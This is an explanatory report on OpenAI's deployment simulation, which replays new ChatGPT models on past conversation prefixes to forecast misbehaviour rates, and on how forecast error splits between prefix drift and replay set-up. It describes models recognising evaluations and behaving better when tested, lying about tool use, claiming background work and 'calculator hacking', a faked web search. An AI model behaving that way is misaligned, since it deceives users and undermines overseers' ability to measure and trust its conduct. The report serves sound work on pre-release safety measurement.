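# Recent or long-run production data for forecasting how often a new AI model will misbehave

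## How past conversations are used to forecast misbehaviour rates

AI developers test a language model before releasing it, partly to estimate how often it will misbehave once people use it. For instance, they may want to know how many replies in every 100,000 will contain harassment or report results from a web search the model never ran. A direct way to estimate such rates is to take users' conversations with the previous model, have the new model write its own replies, and count the bad ones. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation.

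The current model's logs go back months, so forecasters have to choose which weeks to sample. Conversations from the latest weeks are probably the most similar to those the new model will have. A longer period covers more kinds of use and depends less on the events of any one fortnight. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used long periods to study four ChatGPT models, but later suspected that recent traffic might have been better.

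Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an earlier form of the method in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. Using real conversations largely avoids this problem. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

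OpenAI piloted the check at the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, traces the pilot to the December research and gives it the modest purpose of catching a large deterioration before release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a similar section, and the card for GPT-5.6 has one on using deployment simulation to forecast changes in disallowed content.

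### The procedure

Call the candidate model X, and call the model whose past conversations supply the material Y. The developer then works through six steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent production conversations with Y, in the product whose deployment is to be simulated.
2. Cut each conversation just after the chosen message and discard the rest. What remains is the prefix, which may include several earlier exchanges.
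3. Have X write the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates production as closely as possible. This is resampling.
4. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any that matter to the list.
5. Freeze a grading procedure for each category c, in practice a prompt for a grader model, and apply it to the resampled replies. The share that the grader flags is the forecast, r_c(X→Y).
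6. After release, apply the same procedure to real traffic from X. The share that the grader flags there is the actual rate, r_c(X).

The arrow points from the model writing the replies to the source of the prefixes, so 5.4→5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's deployment.

Prefixes are drawn by sampling user messages, so a conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. This suits the forecast, which is a rate per 100,000 assistant replies. The earlier assistant turns in the prefix come from Y, and the simulation stops after one reply from X, so the user never reacts to X. This only approximates a real conversation with X, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments.

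These steps do not correct for differences between the sampled conversations and later ones. The developer uses the flagged share as the forecast, so if the sampled weeks contained unusually many requests for violent stories, the forecast for violence will be correspondingly high. Williams and colleagues therefore advise treating each forecast as conditional on the traffic used to make it.

### How a forecast is scored

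Misbehaviour rates vary widely between categories. In GPT-5.4's production traffic, the grader flagged 322 replies per 100,000 for fabricated facts and about 4 for unsafe assistance with self-harm. An error of ten per 100,000 would be small for the first category but very large for the second, so Williams and colleagues mostly score forecasts by ratio. Their symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1×, and if the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both score 1.5×.

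A ratio breaks down when either count is zero. The remedy is Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces the raw share K/N (K flagged replies out of N) with

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

This estimate is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior, which is equivalent to adding one extra reply to the sample and counting it as half bad. The adjustment matters when the sample has only two or three flagged replies, but makes almost no difference when it has hundreds.

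In an invented example, a developer replays 200,000 prefixes and the grader flags two replies for extremism. The smoothed forecast is 2.5/200,001, or 1.25 per 100,000. After release, the developer samples 700,000 replies and the grader flags 32, which gives 32.5/700,001, or 4.64 per 100,000. The error is 4.64/1.25, about 3.7×. If the grader had flagged three replies in the replay instead of two, the error would be 2.7×, and if it had flagged one, 6.2×. With none flagged, the error would be 18.6×, or infinite without smoothing. These rates are close to a real case, in which Williams and colleagues forecast 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism in GPT-5.4 and later measured 4.6.

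For categories this rare, much of the error can come from chance in sampling, whichever weeks the prefixes come from. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a behaviour needs a true rate of about 3 per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the study, gives a lower limit of one in 200,000 messages for the company's own experiments.

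The formal hypothesis tests use another score, the binomial negative log-likelihood. For a forecast p and an observed count of K in N it equals

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and it measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. Lower is better. Unlike the ratio, this score gives common misbehaviours much more weight than rare ones, since being wrong by half about something that happens 300 times in 100,000 produces far more surprise in total than being wrong by half about something that happens four times.

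### The conversations and the categories

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, after software had removed account identifiers and identifiable information. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and traffic through the API (the interface that other companies' software uses). They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which the processing software could not handle. The same filters apply to the data used to make the forecasts and the data used to check them, so the exclusions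 need not make the forecasts less accurate. However, the forecasts cover only ordinary chat without attachments, so their accuracy is weak evidence about a company's automated agents.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed content, such as harassment, hate, sexual content and encouragement of emotional reliance on the model. The other nine cover misaligned behaviour and evaluation awareness. These include lying about tools, claiming to work in the background, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5 Thinking, at high reasoning effort, graded only the last assistant reply in each conversation. For the misalignment categories, it also read the candidate model's reasoning.

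The published rates are rates of flagged replies, and the grader that flags them makes mistakes. The same grader labels the simulated and the real replies, so if it consistently flagged twice as many replies as it should, the error would cancel out of the ratio between the two rates, but it would not cancel if the grader's tendency to over-flag differed between the two samples.

### The baselines and the registration

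A forecasting method is useful only if it beats easier ones, so Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two alternatives. One is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the old one. The other is Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult production prompts that OpenAI already reports in its system cards.

Challenging Prompts consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, so the scores are very different from production rates. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, while the grader flagged 0.063% of its production replies for harassment. To convert such scores into rates, the team fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales to three earlier models' results in each category. The fit is fragile because it estimates two parameters from only three points. The comparison covers nine of the eleven disallowed-content categories.

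The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team first registered its predictions on 6 March 2026 on the Open Science Framework, a public registry of research plans. After the release, the team made the replay set-up more realistic, computed new forecasts and registered those on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The GPT-5.4 forecasts in the main analysis, which OpenAI's announcement calls "pre-registered", were therefore made before the team saw the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

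Two corrections followed once the outcomes were known. One repaired an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and made that baseline stronger. The other concerned GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which someone had transcribed as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. The wrong figure had flattered the simulation. Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages, and the tests move a good deal between them:

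| Stage | Simulation better than previous rate | p | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First registration, 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The category counts and the p-values both use the log-likelihood score. The last row is the one to use, but Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat that row's p-value of 0.047 as confirmation.

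The revision also changed individual forecasts considerably. The figures OpenAI published in the GPT-5.4 card imply a forecast of 47 flagged replies per 100,000 for sexual content. The revised forecast was 92, closer to the measured rate of 110. For harassment, the revision lowered the forecast from 47 to 37, further from the measured rate of 63. The card gives GPT-5.2's rate for sexual content as about 60 per 100,000, while the later paper gives it as 89. Something besides the replay set-up therefore seems to have changed, so the original and revised forecasts are not fully comparable.

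### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×, with errors in the tail roughly ten times larger. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlate at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because the categories differ in frequency by a factor of a hundred or more, so any forecast that predicts far more fabricated facts than extremism will score well. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21×, for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 and measured at 35.2.

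Deployment simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the disallowed-content categories in three releases, the production rate changed by at least 1.5× in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell while the real one rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation's lead was much narrower, at 20 of 27 correct against 16 of 27.

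The evidence that the simulation outperforms the previous-rate baseline is weaker. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a better log-likelihood score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value of 0.66 means that if neither forecast were really better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The median error, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, is about 1.5× for both the simulation and the baseline, which carries over GPT-5.2's rates.

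A few common categories determine the average. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the simulation forecast 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast 127. Relative to the baseline, the gain on the first category and the loss on the second almost cancel. The simulation would have come out ahead on average without fabricated facts and far behind without lying about tools, so its failure to beat the baseline is weak evidence about how it performs on a typical category.

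Williams and colleagues explain the result by noting that many of GPT-5.4's rates stayed close to GPT-5.2's, and that their pipeline has a bias that shows mainly in such stable categories. Measured by ratio, the simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is a fair description of where the method is useful, but developers can't use it to decide in advance when to run the simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will move. The comparison also favours the simulation in the categories that changed more, because the old rate is by definition wrong by at least 1.5× in each of them.

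The method can detect large changes in misbehaviour rates but is unreliable for small ones. A forecast can be wrong because the replay set-up differs from production, which appears to be the main cause for calculator hacking, or because the sampled prefixes differ from what users write after release. The choice of weeks to sample from affects only the second source of error.

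## How a change in conversations becomes forecast error

Suppose that the replay set-up reproduces production perfectly, so that any error comes from the prefixes. The candidate model X then has the same chance, m(h), of misbehaving on a given prefix h in a replay as with a live user. Each category of misbehaviour has its own m, because a prefix that often leads the model to produce harassment may carry no risk of a fabricated fact.

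Let D_Y(h) be the share of the sampled traffic that consists of prefix h, and let D_X(h) be its share of the traffic that X meets after release. The forecast and the actual rate average the same chances with different weights:

forecast: r(X→Y) = Σ D_Y(h) m(h)

actual rate: r(X) = Σ D_X(h) m(h)

Williams and colleagues define both rates but do not write out the difference between them, which takes one line:

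r(X) − r(X→Y) = Σ [D_X(h) − D_Y(h)] m(h).

The shares in each distribution add up to 1, so the differences in square brackets add up to 0. If m were the same for every prefix, the error would therefore be zero however much the traffic changed.

A second form shows what has to happen for the error to be large. Let w(h) = D_X(h)/D_Y(h), so that w is 2 for a prefix that becomes twice as common after release. Provided that the sampled traffic includes every prefix that X will meet, the average of w over the sampled traffic is Σ D_Y(h) w(h) = Σ D_X(h) = 1. Writing E_Y for an average over the sampled traffic,

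r(X) − r(X→Y) = E_Y[w m] − E_Y[w] E_Y[m] = Cov_Y(w, m).

The forecast error is the covariance between how much more common a prefix becomes (its growth) and how often X misbehaves on it (its risk). The error is positive, meaning the forecast is too low, when the prefixes that become more common are mostly ones on which X misbehaves more than average. It is negative, meaning the forecast is too high, when traffic moves away from such prefixes, and zero when growth and risk are unrelated.

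Since Williams and colleagues score forecasts by ratio, it also helps to divide one rate by the other:

r(X) / r(X→Y) = Σ [D_Y(h) m(h) / r(X→Y)] w(h).

The quantity in square brackets is the share of misbehaving replies in the replay that come from prefix h, so the ratio is the average of w over those replies. A forecast is too low by a factor of two only if the prefixes behind those replies become twice as common on average.

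Long prefixes rarely recur word for word, so in practice h has to stand for a kind of conversation and m(h) for the average risk within that kind. The formulas then hold only if the mix of conversations within each kind stays the same.

### Role-play and recipes

In an invented example, users have two kinds of conversation, ordinary chats and role-play. X misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary chats and in 1,000 of every 100,000 in role-play. Role-play makes up 2% of the sampled prefixes, but its share doubles to 4% after release.

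| Kind of conversation | Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies of that kind | Share of sample | Contribution to forecast | Share after release | Contribution to actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 5 | 98% | 4.9 | 96% | 4.8 |
| Role-play | 1,000 | 2% | 20.0 | 4% | 40.0 |
| All | | 100% | 24.9 | 100% | 44.8 |

The forecast is 24.9 per 100,000 and the actual rate is 44.8, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8, although only two messages in every hundred have changed kind. If instead 40 messages in every hundred moved from recipes to homework, and X misbehaved at the same low rate on both, the forecast would still be exactly right.

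General statistics on how people use a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to forecast error. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together make up nearly 80% of conversations. Social and emotional topics account for 2%, according to Campaign Asia's report on the same research, *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds*. If that 2% became 4%, a chart of topics would barely change, but the rate at which a model encourages emotional reliance might nearly double. The large topics matter more for fabricated facts, because a model can invent a fact in answer to almost any request for information.

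The covariance formula needs an extra term if users start having conversations of a kind that the sample lacks altogether. Suppose that these make up a share ν of the traffic after release, and that X misbehaves in them at an average rate of m_new. Then

r(X) − r(X→Y) = Cov_Y(w, m) + ν [m_new − r(X→Y)].

In the example above, suppose that a new kind of conversation, as risky as role-play, makes up 1% of the traffic, while the old kinds keep the same proportions relative to each other. The actual rate rises from 24.9 to 34.7 per 100,000, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4. The developer cannot remove this error by reweighting the sampled conversations, because none of them resembles the new kind.

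### Changes that begin before the release

Some changes in traffic already appear in the old model's logs when the developer makes a forecast. The developer can capture these by better choosing which weeks of logs to forecast from.

The slowest change is in what people use the product for. Campaign Asia reports that technical help, including programming, fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to around 5%, while messages about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% in a year. Drift at this pace adds little forecast error over a few months. If the fall in technical help took a year and was steady, its share would shrink by about 11% in seven weeks, the time from the middle of a 14-week window to its end. For a misbehaviour found only in technical conversations, a forecast from such a window would be too high by a factor of about 1.1.

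The effect can be much larger over several years. Sheahan and Carroll replayed prefixes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were within about 3× of production rates on average. The forecasts were worst in six categories involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these six as in the other categories, but they also give an average error of only 3.6× for all the misalignment categories, most of which belong to the six. The two figures must come from different kinds of average, so the finding that errors were larger in the six categories is more reliable than the factor of 37. WildChat also differs from production in ways besides its age.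 Its users chose to share their conversations, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

Seasons and world events change traffic faster. The GPT-5.2 conversations in OpenAI's study ran from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the Christmas holidays, while the target window for GPT-5.4 ran from 12 to 26 March. An election or a terrorist attack may lead people to spend two weeks asking questions that hardly anyone asked a month earlier. How well those two weeks represent later traffic depends on how long people keep asking those questions.

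New tools change both what users ask for and how a model can fail. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company opened a directory of apps on 18 December 2025, one week into the GPT-5.2 window. The apps let ChatGPT work with outside services during a conversation. Prefixes from before that date involve fewer of these services, so they give the model fewer chances to misreport what a service returned.

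The developer can also change which conversations reach a model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model partway through (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 3 October OpenAI announced in its release notes that conversations showing acute distress would go to GPT-5 Instant, the faster version without extended reasoning, unless the user had chosen a reasoning model.

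Both dates fall within the GPT-5 sampling window, which runs from 7 August to 11 November. For part of that period, OpenAI was sending reasoning models extra conversations of the kind that carries a high risk of unsafe replies about self-harm. A forecast for GPT-5.1 from the whole window would include these conversations, while one from the last five weeks would mostly leave them out. The published rates show no obvious effect. Williams and colleagues forecast 6.2 flagged self-harm replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and measured 5.5. But 5.5 per 100,000 is only about 11 replies in a sample of 200,000, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

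Privacy rules and product settings can change what the logs contain even if users keep writing the same things. At the end of September 2025, OpenAI let parents exclude their teenagers' conversations from model training. In January 2026, it introduced a separate space for health conversations, which it does not use to train its foundation models. If safety researchers work under the same restrictions, some conversations about self-harm or illness will be missing from their sample.

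In another example, ChatGPT began turning pasted text of more than 5,000 characters into an attachment for some paying users on 25 March 2026. Williams and colleagues exclude conversations with attachments, so from that date their filter would remove many conversations about long documents that it previously kept. The change came one day before GPT-5.4's target window ended, too late to affect that window much. It would matter more when forecasting the next model from GPT-5.4 traffic that included conversations from before and after the change.

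Like the study's other exclusions, a rule of this kind causes a measurable error only if it changes between the sample and the target window. If it applies throughout, the later logs leave out the same kinds of conversations, so they can't be used to check whether the forecast holds for those conversations.

The dates in OpenAI's study show how much can happen after sampling stops. The last GPT-5.2 conversation in the sample dates from 31 January, almost five weeks before the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March. The release notes list several changes between then and the end of the target window:

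| Date in 2026 | Change in ChatGPT | Possible effect on prefixes | Visible in GPT-5.2 logs before 5 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | OpenAI retires GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other older models | Their users move to newer models | Yes |
| 20 February | Thinking models can take in more text at once | Longer conversations | Yes |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 can present a plan and let the user redirect it mid-reply | New kinds of user message | No |
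| 11 March | OpenAI retires GPT-5.1, and its open Thinking conversations continue on GPT-5.4 | More prefixes with replies by an older model | No |
| 18 March | Free users who choose Thinking get the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, as do paying users who reach their limit | Different users and fewer very long sessions in GPT-5.4's logs | No |

The effects in the third column are conjectures, and nobody has published evidence that any of these changes altered a misbehaviour rate. Sampling up to 4 March would have included the first two changes, but no sampling window could have included the last three.

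### Changes that come with the release

OpenAI says a major concern about deployment simulation is that a launch can change the messages users send, especially where people adapt to what the new model can do. The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 changed who uses reasoning models. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) reports that only about 1% of non-paying users had sent a question to a reasoning model such as o3 before the release. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that daily use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

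Free users' use of reasoning models therefore grew at least sevenfold, compared with about 3.4-fold among Plus subscribers. If the number of people on each plan stayed about the same, the ratio of free to Plus users among those using reasoning models at least doubled in a few days. A developer forecasting GPT-5 Thinking's behavior from o3's conversations would have sampled mainly people who had picked a reasoning model from a menu, even if the conversations came from the last day before the launch.

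Altman's figures show a change in users but do not establish a forecast error. They count people rather than messages, and they do not show whether the newcomers had riskier conversations. If free users asked reasoning models for homework help just as subscribers did, the covariance would be close to zero. OpenAI's study cannot show whether the change in users caused an error, because its earliest forecast used GPT-5 traffic to predict GPT-5.1's behavior.

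Four months later OpenAI partly reversed the change. ChatGPT had been using software called a router to send some users' questions to the Thinking model automatically. On 11 December, the day it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI stopped this for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing *WIRED*, reports that this affected hundreds of millions of people. GPT-5.1's Thinking conversations with these users therefore included questions the router had selected, while GPT-5.2's included only questions from people who had asked for Thinking themselves.

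This change could not appear in logs of GPT-5.1 traffic, but OpenAI had planned it and knew the date. If OpenAI's records show how each message reached the model, it could drop the routed messages from the sample before forecasting. Planned changes like this are easier to handle than users' reactions to a model, which the developer has to guess.

New abilities also change what people try to do with a model. Campaign Asia reports a spike in messages about images and other media in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image generation in ChatGPT. A developer's logs from the year before would have contained very few such requests, and those few would have reflected what the old system could do. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their good forecasts from one GPT-5 model to the next are no evidence that the method would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

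The study's target window runs from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release, so it excludes the first rush of experiments and ends before users have had much time to learn what the model is good for. If people take months to bring a model harder or riskier tasks, the resulting error will not appear in the study.

### Earlier replies written by the old model

Even if users behaved exactly the same way after a release, the prefixes would change, because they contain the model's own earlier replies. In a replay, X answers the fifth message of a conversation whose first four replies came from Y. After release, X will usually have written those four replies, and the user will have reacted to them.

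This affects every prefix except those that contain only a user's opening message. When a developer samples messages uniformly, the expected share of prefixes with at least one reply by the old model is 1 − 1/L, where L is the average number of user messages per conversation. That share is 80% when the average is five, and it is higher for products with longer conversations.

The old model's replies probably pull forecasts towards that model's rate. Suppose the old model, Y, refuses to continue a hateful story, but the new model, X, would agree. In the replay, X is given a conversation in which the assistant has already refused, and it may refuse too. In production, X would have agreed at the start and would by then be several replies into the story, so the forecast would be too low. If X is stricter than Y, the replay gives it conversations in which Y has already complied, and the forecast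 may be too high.

The published rates are consistent with such a pull. In ten of the 12 large changes in disallowed content whose direction the simulation predicted correctly, the forecast lay between the old and new production rates. For hate in GPT-5.1, for example, the rate rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000, and the forecast was 20.2. Differences between the replay set-up and production could also produce this pattern, as could a real shift in users' requests. Selecting categories for their large measured changes also favours cases in which chance exaggerated the change, and a forecast would tend to fall short of those.

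If old replies were a major cause of forecast error, letting X write more of the conversation should help. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful gain, which is evidence against a large effect, although Williams and colleagues publish no figures for those preliminary experiments, and OpenAI still lists the single-turn limit as something that may be worth improving. In a longer simulation, the real user's next message no longer fits once X's reply differs from Y's, so the developer needs another model to play the user. If that model writes differently from a real user, this can cancel any gain from replacing the old replies.

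## How much of the forecast error came from the prefixes

After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues replayed the model on prefixes from its own deployment, which is impossible before release. This run, 5.4→5.4, uses the same replay set-up as the forecast but takes its prefixes from GPT-5.4's real traffic. Comparing it with the forecast and with the production rate separates prefix-distribution error from environment error.

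### Splitting the error in two

| Rates compared | What differs between them | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4→5.2 and 5.4→5.4 | Source of the prefixes | Prefix-distribution error |
| 5.4→5.4 and GPT-5.4 production | Replay or live use | Environment error |
| 5.4→5.2 and GPT-5.4 production | Both | Full error |

Because these errors are ratios, they combine by multiplication:

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)] × [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)].

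If both factors on the right are above 1, they compound, so factors of 1.5 and 2 give a total error of 3×. If one is above 1 and the other below, they partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the replay on the new model's own prefixes gives 20, and the production rate is 12. The change in prefixes has doubled the rate, and the replay set-up overstates it by a factor of 1.7, so the forecast is too low by only a factor of 1.2. Fixing the replay set-up but keeping the old prefixes would make the forecast worse.

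The full error can be small even when both of its parts are large, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, Williams and colleagues forecast 15.9 flagged replies per 100,000 for violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4 and measured exactly that rate, which could mean either that both parts were small or that two large errors cancelled.

Environment error includes anything that makes a replayed reply differ from a live one on the same prefix, such as different sampling software or a web search that returns different results. It also includes differences in how software processes the two sets of replies before grading. Prefix-distribution error includes changes in what users ask and the effect of the old model's earlier replies. Every sampling window before the release contains the old model's replies, so a better window can remove only part of this error.

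### The worst forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues found, somewhat to their surprise, that the replay set-up caused most of the largest errors. The largest total error was 21×, for calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the measured rate was 35.2. With a perfect set-up, the largest error in any of the 20 categories would have been about 2.5×.

The miss is too large to be due to chance. At the production rate, 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases of calculator hacking, but the replay produced about three. If the change in prefixes altered the rate by at most 2.5×, the rate in the 5.4→5.4 run was no higher than about 4 per 100,000, so the environment error was at least 8×. A developer who used GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 as the forecast would have been wrong by 3.2×.

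An unrealistic replay could plausibly suppress calculator hacking, because the model can only do it by using its browser tool. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they sampled replies through different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since addressed this. The problem did not affect every misbehaviour involving tools, since the same replay forecast the rate of lying about tools almost exactly.

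Public data also suggest that calculator hacking does not depend much on how old the prefixes are. When Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 reply to WildChat conversations that were two to three years old, it committed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its production rate. Because they tested GPT-5.1, the result supports the environment explanation for GPT-5.4 only indirectly.

Only four of the 20 full errors exceeded 2.5×: calculator hacking, extremism (3.5×), emotional reliance (3.0×) and fabricated facts (just over 2.5×). In the other 16 categories, the full error was small enough that the prefixes alone could have caused it, so the 2.5× limit does not show which error was larger. Williams and colleagues' charts show that environment error dominates in the categories with the highest errors, but the paper does not give numbers for the split in each category.

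The 2.5× limit also depends on the replay set-up, because both runs used to measure prefix-distribution error share its flaws. If the set-up halves the risk of misbehaviour on every prefix, the ratio between the two runs does not change. But if it suppresses misbehaviour mainly on the riskiest prefixes, the runs will understate the effect of those prefixes becoming more common.

In an invented example, requests for arithmetic grow from 1% to 3% of traffic. In production, the model misbehaves on 1,000 of every 100,000 such requests and on 5 of every 100,000 others, so the overall rate rises from 15 to 35 per 100,000, a factor of 2.3. In a replay with a faulty browser tool, the model misbehaves on only 50 of every 100,000 arithmetic requests and on the same share of others as before, so the overall rate rises from 5.5 to 6.4 per 100,000, a factor of 1.2. A developer would conclude from the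 replay that the prefixes hardly mattered, although they would cause an error of 2.3× once the tool worked.

The estimate of the error that would remain after a perfect repair assumes that the repair would not change the ratio between the two runs. This assumption is a particular concern for calculator hacking, because the replay reproduced so little of it.

### The same split for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

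Williams and colleagues publish this analysis only for GPT-5.4, but an appendix table in their paper appears to contain the figures needed for the two earlier releases. The table gives two simulated rates per release for each of nine categories of disallowed content. For sexual content at the release of GPT-5.2, the rates are 56.2 and 37.8 per 100,000. The second is the forecast, 5.2→5.1. Williams and colleagues do not state which run produced the first, but it appears to be the old model on its own prefixes, 5.1→5.1.

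The figures support this reading. The first rate in each pair is usually close to the old model's production rate. For hate in GPT-5.1, the first rate is 37.9 and the production rate is 38.0. For sexual content involving minors in GPT-5.2, they are 7.3 and 7.2. The first rate cannot be the earlier forecast for the old model, which was 20.2 for hate in GPT-5.1. Charts in the same appendix also include runs labelled 5.1→5.1 and 5.2→5.2.

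If this is right, the table gives GPT-5.2's rates on both GPT-5.1's prefixes and its own, so each error can be found by division. Williams and colleagues do not report the errors below, which are calculated here from the published, rounded rates.

| Category, GPT-5.2 | Rate per 100,000 on GPT-5.1 prefixes | Rate on its own prefixes | Production rate | Prefix-distribution error | Environment error |
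|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.8× | 1.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.2× | 1.1× |
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 | 2.7× | 1.1× |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| Violence | 5.6 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 1.4× | 1.0× |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.3× | 1.5× |
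| Non-violent wrongdoing | 22.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 1.1× | 1.5× |

On these figures, the prefixes caused the larger error in seven of the nine categories, including the four with the largest full errors. They also explain why the simulation got the direction wrong for sexual content, its only such mistake among the large changes in disallowed content. On its own prefixes, GPT-5.2 produced sexual content at close to the production rate.

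The same arithmetic for GPT-5.1 gives a more even split:

| Model forecast | Prefix-distribution error, median (maximum) | Environment error, median (maximum) | Full error, median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.2× (2.7×) | 1.3× (2.1×) | 1.4× (2.0×) |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.7× (4.8×) | 1.2× (1.5×) | 1.9× (4.0×) |

The medians for GPT-5.1 don't show the large differences between categories. For hate, the model produced 20.2 flagged replies per 100,000 on GPT-5's prefixes, 37.9 on its own and 38.0 in production, so nearly all the error came from the prefixes. For harassment, the rates were 38.6, 34.2 and 70.4, so the error came from the environment. For non-violent wrongdoing, the rates were 21.3, 30.4 and 23.6, so a 1.4× error from the prefixes and a 1.3× error from the environment mostly cancelled, leaving a full error of only 1.1×.

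The harassment forecasts seem to have a persistent environment error. Replaying each model on its own prefixes gave rates that were too low for GPT-5 (27.5 against 32.0 in production), GPT-5.1 (34.2 against 70.4) and GPT-5.2 (37.6 against 56.0). Sampling prefixes from different weeks would not correct this.

### How far to trust the recalculation

Some of the errors depend on very few replies. If each run covered about 200,000 prefixes, GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 1.3 per 100,000 comes from only two flagged replies. Two more flagged replies would have reduced the prefix-distribution error from 4.8× to 2.8×.

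OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a method for judging whether two rates differ by more than chance. If the two samples contain k₁ and k₂ flagged replies, the effective count is

k_eff = 1 / (1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

If the true rates are equal, the measured rates should differ by a factor of at most about e^(1.645/√k_eff) in 90% of cases, where k_eff is the effective count. For self-harm in GPT-5.2, the counts are roughly 2 and 12, so k_eff is 1.7 and the limit is 3.5×. The observed difference of 4.8× exceeds this limit, but the approximation is poor for counts this small.

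If each run had 200,000 replies, four of GPT-5.2's nine prefix-distribution errors exceed their limits, compared with about one expected by chance: self-harm, violent wrongdoing, sexual content and hate. For GPT-5.1, the errors for hate and sexual content involving minors are clearly over their limits, and the error for non-violent wrongdoing is barely over. GPT-5.1's median of 1.2× is about what chance would produce with counts of this size, even if the prefixes had not changed.

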